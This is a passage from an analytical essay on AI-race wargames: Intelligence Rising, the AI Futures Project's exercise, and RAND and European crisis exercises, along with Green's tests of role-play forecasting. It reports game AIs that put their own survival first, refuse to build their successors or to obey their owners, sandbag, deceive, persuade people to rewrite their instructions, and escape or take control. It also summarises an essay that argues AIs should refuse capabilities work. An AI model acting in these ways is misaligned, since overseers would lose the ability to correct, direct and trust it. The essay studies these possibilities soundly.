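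This revision relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would otherwise be. Since algorithms account for half of progress in the scenario, overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast. METR's central figures put it at about 1.7 times, ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, in which case overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

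Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier and that some forecasters are now overreacting. He also warns against any plan that would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it took longer.

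## Role-playing games between labs and states

*AI 2027* sets out how every government and company would react, including a Chinese leadership its writers did not know well. In a role-playing game, different people decide how each one reacts. Each player tries to get what their own character wants, usually without knowing what the others have planned. Two such games deal with a race to build very advanced AI: Intelligence Rising, which began in 2017, and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, which starts partway through the *AI 2027* story.

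### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). For the first two years it had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes about 30 of these early games. Players could attempt anything, from breaking up a technology company to stealing its research, and a facilitator decided what happened. To allow for surprises, the facilitators suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely.

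In one early game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and news that someone had built artificial general intelligence. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe.

Stories as varied as this are hard to compare, so the designers added a fixed cast and rules for research. In the version that players have used most, two teams play states and two play technology companies, usually with two or three people to a team. A turn goes roughly like this:

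1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as a regulation, a treaty, a cyberattack or the nationalization of a company.
3. Each team divides its research effort among the technologies it wants to develop.
4. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
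5. The facilitator works out the results together, announces the public ones, and tells each team privately how its secret projects went.

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), which the facilitator considers when deciding whether a policy action succeeds.

In the 2019 rules, teams rolled dice to determine whether their research succeeded, with one die for each unit of "talent" they put into a project. If a project needed at least one six, the chance of success was 17% with one die, 42% with three and 67% with six. More talent improved a team's odds, but a team with little could still succeed where a team with more failed. Teams could also poach talent from one another.

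Research follows a technology tree, in which teams must develop simpler technologies before they can start on more advanced ones. The online version has two branches with numbered levels, one for language and understanding the world, and one for learning to act in complex environments. At the fourth level, a team can build "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New technologies also create "concerns," harms that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

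When a team builds the final system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe, and players must choose whether to go ahead before they know the result. The winner of the race can therefore still cause a disaster for everyone, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

### Patterns in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

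Companies often stressed the importance of safety to governments while neglecting it in their own labs. The rules make this tempting because a company can talk about safety in negotiations without giving anything up, but if it uses one of its two policy actions on safety, it has only one left for everything else that turn. To tell whether a company is serious, a government would have to see how the company uses its resources, which the company can keep secret.

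Players tended to form blocs by nation, with each company siding with its own government. The roles encourage this, since the 2019 version had an American government and company and a Chinese government and company. But in the earlier games, Avin and colleagues also saw stable alliances between governments and between the heads of rival AI labs.

Espionage was common, and teams in second place attacked the leaders. Under these rules, a team that steals a technology avoids the cost and uncertainty of developing it, and a team that sabotages the leader gains time for its own research. This behavior fits the argument that a large technological lead gives rivals a reason to steal or attack. The games add some evidence that people will act on this reasoning without being told to, although attacking is much easier when no one can get hurt.

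Agreements reached late in a game often broke down. By then, a team might be one lucky roll away from the final technology, and it could keep working in secret. In the earliest games, each turn represented a year or two, so a team that kept its promise could lose a lot of time before discovering that another had cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's models predict trouble when rivals learn of each other's decisions this slowly.

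Promises made late in a game are probably weaker than they would be in real life. Players know the game will end that afternoon, so they can break a promise in the last turn without having to deal with the other side again. Real governments usually expect to keep dealing with each other, but they might behave more like the players if they believed that superintelligence would settle the contest for good.

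In most games, governments also failed to keep up with the companies. Their policies mostly responded to harms that had already appeared, and even policies meant to prevent harm were often too weak given how fast AI was progressing. This is partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences unless governments acted early. But the rules did not force governments to wait, and most groups of players knew more about AI than the general public does.

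Players rarely chose to stop developing more advanced AI. In almost all of the games with the 2019 rules, they put all their spare resources into it, even when they did not know what it would be useful for and earlier advances had already caused problems. The format may be partly responsible here too, because a technology tree shows players a series of locked technologies and lets them unlock one each turn, which makes continuing feel like the point of the game.

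*AGI multi agent alignment simulation* compares Intelligence Rising's patterns with a simulation that has no human players. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each run the company that made them, competing for compute, money and influence in yearly steps. In another of the listed patterns, which bears on chip controls, supply chain disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable. If language models behave like human players in such a simulation, that will only weakly confirm the patterns, because the models' training data includes many stories about AI races.

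### What came before the better outcomes

The games that went well usually involved cooperation between competitors. Avin and colleagues found that agreements on safety, together with some limits on destabilizing uses of AI, consistently helped and were often necessary for all players to get a good result. Players agreed more easily if they were already inclined to cooperate, or if they began early and kept extending the agreement. They also cooperated when they saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion or a major accident, and this could bring together even teams that had been spying on or sabotaging each other.

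Teams that start cooperating early can find out whether a partner keeps its word while they can still recover from a broken promise. They also have time to work out how to check on each other before anyone is close to the final technology. Waiting for an accident to prompt cooperation is riskier, because although a small accident might unite the players, a large one could bring about the outcome in which everyone loses.

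The 43 games support early cooperation, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from the agreements and how much from the players. Cooperative players will probably sign a treaty early and also refrain from attacking one another, so their games might go well even without the treaty. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly choosing which groups start with an agreement in place and comparing the endings, but the 43 games were not set up this way.

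### How reliable the record is

The facilitators filled in a written form after only 17 of the 43 games. Even if every form mentioned espionage, that would show only that it happened in at least 17 games, or about 40%. The facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but much of the study depends on what three facilitators remembered, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The three separately wrote answers to the same questions, then grouped them by theme in a session led by a co-author who had not facilitated the games. This method is good for finding themes the facilitators agree on, but it cannot turn "often" or "common" into a percentage.

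The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study. Players can try almost any policy action, so a facilitator has to decide on the spot whether a spy gets caught or a treaty calms the markets. A facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally steer the game toward that outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the three regularly exchanged lessons from their games. Agreement among the facilitators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

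Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other groups included four from AI companies, seven from think tanks or nonprofits, and many students. The study has no category for governments, though three groups were listed as "other." Expert players should make more realistic moves, but players who have all read the same arguments about racing may behave as those arguments predict.

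Many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of how the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab thinks. Company and lab leaders would make the first decisions about recursive self-improvement. The games are also fairly old, since more than half of the period in which they were played came before the release of ChatGPT, and the study leaves out games that used a set of AI policies the designers added in 2023.

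### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's game covers a later and much shorter period. According to the project's *About Us*, it starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research in both countries. The game takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players, in roles such as the American president, the head of a lab, China or the AI itself. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

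The group starts there because it regards April 2027 as the last point in its story that it can predict with much confidence. After that, governments might do something drastic. Players therefore enter a race that is already close. They cannot prevent the theft or negotiate years in advance, when Intelligence Rising's players had the best chance of a lasting agreement.

Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. Eight rounds would fill the four hours and, at three months each, advance the story by two years. A player has half an hour to deal with everything a president or company would face in a quarter. Real leaders would also be short of time in an intelligence explosion, but they would have staff, and both they and their rivals would need days or weeks to carry out a decision.

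In the exercise, AI improves each round at the pace set out in AI 2027 unless players interfere, for example by agreeing to pause or by destroying data centers. This pace assumes that the returns to research are high and that compute doesn't limit AI progress much. If either assumption is wrong, the crisis the players are practicing for would come much more slowly or not at all. The exercise is useful for exploring what people might do in an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence about whether one will happen.

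The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and most games have ended with superintelligence. Sometimes governments hardly noticed and the leading company took control. Every game included cyberattacks. In some games China invaded Taiwan, and in a few a world war broke out. These results resemble AI 2027 but don't independently confirm it, because the exercises helped shape the story and later games began from its version of 2027.

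Only a few of the games have public accounts, so outsiders cannot check how often a given event happened. A reader of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had heard several interesting and very funny stories from the games and asked whether anyone had collected them. Funny stories spread more easily than typical ones, so the published games may be a poor sample. Some sessions also follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people describe what happened but not who was involved.

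Reliance on the facilitator is another weakness, as it is in Intelligence Rising. One player wanted to trust that the game would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that everything depended on how many quick decisions the game master had time to make. The same player thought they had learned about as much from a similar game that lasted an hour and a half as from an AI Futures session of more than six hours.

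A digital version could help with the shortage of records. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a plan to have language models play most of the characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. The team hopes millions of people will play it. If the software saved every move, researchers could count how often races, treaties and takeovers occurred, and change one assumption at a time. The results would depend heavily on how well language models imitate presidents and chief executives.

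### Playing the AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams play companies and states but no team plays the AI, whereas the AI Futures exercise assigns that role to a player. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people and wrote about it in June 2025 in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Other players took the roles of the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one player represented everyone who works on AI safety.

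Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which could have matched human values but did not. The character was not evil and could want good things for people, but it was supposed to choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

The dice represent a lab's uncertainty about what values a powerful model will have once it is trained. Adler and the AI Futures Project both believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Rolling for these values also stops the person playing the AI from always choosing the most exciting villain. But whoever writes the list of possible values decides how often the AI will be dangerous. If half the results on the dice are bad, about half the games will have a misaligned AI, however likely misalignment really is.

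Adler also noted that the AI becomes more capable every round and should soon be much smarter than the person playing it. A real superintelligence would probably have better plans than any of Adler's, which makes the game too easy for the human characters. But the game may also be too hard for them, because if one person speaks for every copy of an AI, the copies never misunderstand or betray one another, while the human characters argue constantly. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, investigators expose Agent-4 by questioning copies that cannot coordinate their lies.

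Facilitators can soften this by splitting the AI into factions. In one game, copies with different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, frequently came into conflict. A critic of the game objected that the real world would have thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that compute is distributed very unevenly. The copies running in OpenAI's data centers shared nearly the same instructions and made up about 20% of the AI population at first, and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest factions had roughly 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The smaller ones could cause trouble or give warnings but did not decide the outcome.

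### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa of METR played in two AI Futures games in which different governments were cautious. In the first, which resembled the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the American government was far more competent and worried about AI than Kwa expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China," the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their characters would in real life. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

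Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power, specifically what each government could expect without a deal. The United States had more compute and more international influence. If talks failed, it could carry on, probably win the race, and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose the race, so it was willing to accept almost any agreement that guaranteed it a share of the future. In the first game it made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

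A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the future is worth 100 points in total, and that if AI doesn't take over, the United States has an 80% chance of winning everything and China has a 20% chance. A cautious government thinks a race carries a 50% risk of takeover, while a less cautious one thinks the risk is 10%. A deal would remove the risk and let the two sides divide the 100 points. Each government will accept any share larger than what it expects from racing:

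| Cautious government | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Possible shares for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 18 | 18 to 60 |
| China | 72 | 10 | 10 to 28 |

When the United States is worried, many deals are possible, including an equal one. When only China is worried, the United States needs at least 72 points to stop racing, so China must accept a junior position to get a pause.

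The calculation also suggests that China had some chance of a deal, since a government that feared extinction enough should have been willing to offer the Americans most of the gains. But China's role ruled this out, because its player had to treat American dominance as unacceptable too. If China insisted on at least 30 points in the example, no deal would be possible. Even a generous offer might have failed, because the United States would have had to trust China to keep its side of the bargain after using a pause to catch up.

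Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese side played too timidly and could have pushed harder for a deal at the start. He wants to try the scenario again to see whether a bolder China could win. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and each round covered a few months, so China had perhaps three or four chances to act. A government that started years earlier could build up its compute, find allies, or persuade American officials that the danger was real.

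China's caution also did little to reduce the danger from American labs. Even if China led in safety and put every resource into closing the compute gap, the leading AI would still be in a country that was not worried. This is a problem for any plan that relies on one careful state or company to make AI safe by setting an example. The careful side also needs something the leader wants, or a credible way to stop the leader.

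Two games are too few to separate the effects of bargaining power from luck. The players differed, and the AI's goals were drawn separately for each game. In "Optimal China," the AI sought power within some ethical limits. American labs did not notice this because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided. If the AI had instead shared human values, the lack of a treaty might have mattered much less.

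The AIs also won partly through persuasion, and the facilitator has to decide how persuasive they are. Once rivals have AI advisers, every leader needs one, and the AIs could use every quarrel between people to advance their own goals, even before they were superhuman. Kwa points out that persuasion could turn an obedient AI into a dangerous one, if people under its influence rewrote its official instructions to suit its values. But Kwa is not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games.

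Some events in the second game followed from an existing document that the players used, OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. To the extent that the AI was inclined to follow it, principles such as human rights came first and the system prompt came next. When a power struggle broke out at an American lab, it therefore mattered who was physically at the computers and could write the prompt. A company could decide in advance who can do that, whatever it thinks of the rest of the scenario.

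Missile strikes then destroyed many of the world's data centers, which made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. If the world's AI chips equal 20 months of Taiwanese production, a month of new chips adds 5% to the total. After an attack that destroys three-quarters of the existing chips, a month of production adds 20%. Sabotage meant to slow a race could therefore increase the incentive to fight over the factories. The arguments for deterrence by sabotage mostly concern the attack itself, but this game suggests the scramble to rebuild could be just as dangerous.

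### AIs that refused to build their successors

In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, people are the ones who might apply the brakes. In one AI Futures game, the AIs did. All of them were misaligned, and they declined to start a rapid round of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the superintelligences that would result. The game appears in the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which makes a general case for this behavior. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

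1. A company will try to give each new model the company's own goals, and will probably fail.
2. The new model's goals are therefore unlikely to match those of the model that helped to build it.
3. Once the new model is ready, the company will discard the old one.
4. A model that cares about its own survival or goals therefore has little to gain from building its successor, at least until someone knows how to pass goals on reliably.

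In this situation the AI has the same alignment problem as its makers. If the argument is right, recursive self-improvement could stall when a model understands the danger but can't solve the alignment problem. Any safety this provided would depend on the AI's concern for itself.

The argument depends most on step 2. An AI slightly smarter than people might solve the problem that people could not, and then it would have no reason to stop. Agent-4 does this in *AI 2027*. Some critics also think an AI could improve itself in small steps that preserve its goals, because it already knows which training methods produced a system like itself. On that view, the AI would slow down a little to be careful but would not refuse.

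Competition also discourages AIs from refusing. An AI at one company might reason that another company's AI will go ahead regardless, and the same reasoning keeps human labs racing. In the game every AI held back, perhaps because one person or a few people played them all and could easily agree. If only one AI had refused, it would have achieved much less.

Labs would also be unlikely to accept a refusal. They could retrain the model until it cooperated, or use a different one. This would select for models that believed their successors were safe or hid their doubts. The essay's defenders reply that a model might learn to cooperate only in situations that look like training. That would leave the lab with a model that seemed willing but secretly did poor work, which is what Agent-4's supervisors suspect in the AI 2027 story.

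Other players have seen refusals cause confusion. In one game, the Western AI was aligned, but nobody else knew. Whenever its owners tested its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, the AI's player explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

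In another game, the Trump administration had taken over an American AI company, and the AI refused to improve itself further until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One player said the AI was following its specification but distrusted the leadership. The player thought the game unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values. Still, an AI that refuses orders for good reasons may look much like one trying to seize power, and the people in charge might have only a few days to tell which it is.

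## Crisis exercises for officials, and tests of role-play as a method

RAND has built a series of exercises around a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group that meets in emergencies. If a president had only days to decide whether an AI was dangerous, much of the advice would come from this committee. Some of the players have held the posts they play.

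### The "Day After" format

RAND was running crisis exercises long before modern AI. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes one in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced a hypothetical information-warfare crisis. RAND had already used the same format, called "The Day After," to study nuclear proliferation.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain how the AI version works:

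1. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, opens a meeting set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the crisis, the world is much as it is today.
2. An expert briefs the players, who can ask questions.
3. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider courses of action that their fictional staff has prepared, and recommend one to the president.
4. A second briefing moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.
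5. The facilitator asks how their first decisions look now. In some runs, players also work backward to what could have prevented the crisis.

The exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate any real official. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario. The analysts look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players wished someone had written.

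RAND chose this format because it expects the US government to make much of its policy on AGI in response to crises. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 games in the first year, covering nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations.

### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to a race between states is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes the results. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after its system crosses a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

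Neither briefing shows that anyone has AGI or soon will. China's schedule rests on technical assumptions that could be wrong, and a company that wants government support has reason to call its system a breakthrough. The players realized they had to judge both claims before they could give sensible advice. They wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have an agreed way of working with the companies that build it.

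Players also debated what was holding American labs back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A lab could start using new data within weeks, but a new power plant would probably take longer to build than the 12 months in China's plan. Investment in energy and data centers makes the most sense if compute is the bottleneck.

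The sharpest disagreement was about China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that could destabilize relations with China, and they wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

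So people who had heard the same briefing gave opposite advice. Game theorists usually give a state a single set of payoffs, but here the state's own advisers disagreed about the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, one adviser might favor holding back if there were at least an 11% chance that China would too, while another who feared being left behind more would want at least a 72% chance. If analysts put the chance at 40%, the two would disagree even if they accepted every fact in the briefing. Better intelligence about China would settle the argument only if it moved the estimate below 11% or above 72%.

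The urgency is also worrying because bypassing normal procedures would remove some of the people most likely to question the company's claim, which was the reason for the hurry.

### Sabotage and attribution

The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, in which China already has the better system. US intelligence learns of a Chinese AI called LING MAO, which automates software engineering, including the repair of weaknesses in code. American agencies have long used such weaknesses to access Chinese networks, and they are now losing that access. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan's networks suffer crippling disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove that it is responsible. The AI might have escaped its operators' control,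 or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players favored sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it was gone. Others suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it," because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

A simple example shows why losing access favors acting quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Chinese system is a serious threat. Stopping a real threat gains 100 points, attacking a harmless system loses 40, and sabotage has a 60% chance of working today. Acting now is therefore worth 10 points: 30 from the cases where the threat is real, minus 20 from the cases where it isn't. If the Americans could wait a week, learn the truth and still have a 60% chance of success, waiting would be worth 30. But if patching has cut that chance to 10% by then, waiting is worth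 only 5, so attacking without knowing whether the threat is real scores higher.

Arguments for deterrence by sabotage usually assume that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Cyber Surprise reverses these roles, and the American players responded much as those arguments expect China to. This is some evidence that officials who believe they are losing would seriously consider sabotage, and it is consistent with the frequent espionage in Intelligence Rising, which has very different rules. But RAND wrote the disappearing access into the scenario. It also prepares both turns in advance, so no Chinese player can retaliate in the second turn for an attack in the first, which makes sabotage easier to recommend.

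In Robot Insurgency, an exercise that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players don't know who did it. They said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act quickly to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks around the world. The United States could hardly do both, so a wrong guess about the attacker could be dangerous.

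A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and still spreading. All four groups then wanted to cooperate with China and wished they already had a private channel for it. A government that had mobilized against China in the first week would have damaged the relationship it needed in the second. Players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

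In every run, at least some players also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefense during the attack. Losing control of one AI was therefore also a reason to build another, whereas people often expect an accident to slow AI down. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a common threat sometimes brought rivals together.

### The 26 games on losing control

RAND has since combined 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, in a report on loss of control. The report uses that term broadly, for a period when technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy might all collapse. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula.

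Combining such different games can show which needs recur, but not how likely a government is to lose control, because every game starts with a crisis that RAND chose. The report collects what players believed they would need. A group that can't trace an attack will naturally ask for a way to trace it, but that doesn't show that having one would improve its decisions. RAND could test this by giving the capability to some groups and not to others. Smith and colleagues suggested something similar for later runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly.

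RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, including some that used the Business and Civil Society scenario. The two sets may therefore overlap and total fewer than 52 separate games. In these games, players found no easy answer to the domestic question of how fast to adopt AI. Moving faster to keep up with China could throw people out of work and cause unrest, while slowing down could leave the country behind economically and strategically. Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

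RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI without starting a war could exploit that confusion.

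### The missing players

In Two Moonshots, the company first appears when it asks for help. By then it has decided how to train its system, how much of its research to hand over to AI, and when to tell the government. In the AI Futures exercise, someone plays the head of the lab and makes such decisions during the game. Another player speaks for the AI, which can persuade, bargain or deceive. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency never communicate, so players could only guess what the agents wanted.

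RAND's format therefore reveals a good deal about how officials react to a lab but very little about what happens inside one. It can't show whether a chief executive would hide a warning sign, or whether researchers would hand their work to a model they didn't trust. In *AI 2027*, much of the intelligence explosion happens before anyone would call a meeting like the one RAND simulates.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials had no reliable way to assess the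 model themselves and depended on what the developer chose to share.

They thought public funding and government contracts could give them leverage to demand more information. That seems reasonable, but nobody played the developer, so the exercise couldn't test whether a company would give in. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressure on the first developer could no longer contain the problem.

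China is usually absent from these meetings too, but in some other exercises a player or an AI takes its part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in which players represented American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, then signs that China might have discovered AGI. One player said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." *Red Kraken*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an exercise it ran in July 2026 for members of two House committees, with an AI agent playing China. An AI player is inexpensive, but its moves may reflect what Americans have written about China more than what Chinese leaders would do.

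RAND also has a longer-term game, Tsunami, in which national leaders develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to explore how AGI might change relations between states. A "Day After" game ends when the advisers make their recommendation, but a game covering a longer period can also follow the consequences of a decision. If a government rushes AI into its military to match a rival, for example, its players may later have to deal with the rival's response or with a system they don't fully trust. However, the longer the period, the more the result depends on the designers' assumptions about what AGI would do to an economy or an army.

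### Testing role-play against real conflicts

Even a game that predicts nothing can be useful if it raises possibilities people had overlooked. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) recalls a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on wargames at RAND, that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. In one of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, for example, players pointed out that a rogue AI spreading through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephones and computers that officials would use to coordinate their response. The value of that point doesn't depend on how many groups raised it.

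Claims about what people would probably do can be wrong in a way that a newly noticed problem can't. The best-known test of role-play as a forecasting method is *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand. Green disguised six conflicts whose outcomes were known, including a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a museum by Dutch artists, and asked people to choose each outcome from a short list.

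Some participants simply gave their judgment. Twenty-one game theorists made forecasts using whatever methods they liked. Other participants, many of them students, acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green treated the decision they reached as the forecast. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong later used nine conflicts to test whether people could get the same benefit by only imagining themselves in each party's position.

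| Study | Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, six conflicts | Unaided judgment | 28% |
| 2002, six conflicts | Game theorists | 37% |
| 2002, six conflicts | Role-play | 64% |
| 2011, nine conflicts | Guessing at random | 28% |
| 2011, nine conflicts | Students imagining each role | 33% |
| 2011, nine conflicts | Naval postgraduates imagining each role | 31% |
| 2011, nine conflicts | Groups acting out the roles | 60% |

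Acting out a conflict roughly doubled the accuracy of predictions about it, while imagining the conflict was hardly better than guessing. A likely reason is that one person can't easily work out how each side will react to the other throughout a negotiation. When several people each take one side, they produce those reactions by responding to one another.

Green collected 158 role-play forecasts in 2002, but they concerned only six conflicts, so one unusual conflict could change the average considerably. Green also knew the outcomes when preparing the descriptions, which might have contained unintended hints. Each role-play forecast took about six people, so it cost more than asking an individual. Commentators in the journal that published the 2002 study asked whether it had tested game theory or only game theorists. An expert who reads a short description and picks an outcome may never build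 a model.

The 64% figure is also hard to apply to AI. Most of the conflicts were labor or business disputes, and the right answer was always on the list. Nobody could supply such a list in a real intelligence explosion. Forecasting a series of decisions is harder still. If a game predicted each decision correctly 64% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get four in a row right only 17% of the time. This is a reason to trust the endings of long games less than their individual moves.

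These experiments support RAND's format less than the word "role-play" suggests. RAND's players all play the same side, so when they discuss what China will do next, they are imagining China's position, the method that barely beat guessing. The AI Futures exercise and Intelligence Rising are closer to what Green tested, because rivals respond to each other. But in both games a facilitator also decides whether an attack succeeds or a technology works, and Green's experiments did not test the accuracy of such rulings.

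### Who plays and what the rules allow

The evidence is mixed on whether using officials instead of students improves role-play. The naval postgraduates in the 2011 study did no better than the students when both groups only imagined the roles. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary people responded in 162 pairs of experimental treatments, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

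Officials know things that students don't, such as which agency has the authority to shut down a network and how long it takes. That knowledge should matter more for practical plans than for the general choice between confrontation and cooperation. RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency offer a rough check. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, and in another all 11 were officials. Yet every group wanted to trace the attack, shut down vulnerable systems selectively and cooperate with China against a rogue AI. These conclusions don't seem to depend much on seniority, although the groups' very similar briefings and lists of options may also explain why they agreed.

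An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, shows how designers can vary a game to see what drives the result. In the game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The designers expected them to escalate, because earlier studies of language models in such games had found escalation. The two sides made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides avoided both war and demonstrations. In the first two versions, the players had set their own goals. For the third, the designers left the military balance unchanged but instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

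Instructions like that can rule out a compromise before play begins. Similarly, the Chinese player in Kwa's "Optimal China" game had to treat American dominance as unacceptable. A reader who knows only how a game ended can't tell whether the players rejected a deal or their roles prevented them from accepting one.

Playing the same game many times, with one feature varied at random, would separate these explanations. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe wargames that work as experiments and produce large datasets. They point out that successful deterrence is rarely visible in the historical record, because when a country doesn't attack, observers usually can't tell whether a threat stopped it or it never planned to attack. In a game, researchers can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change course. Booth and Reddie built a game called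 Tantalus to study deterrence in cyberspace this way.

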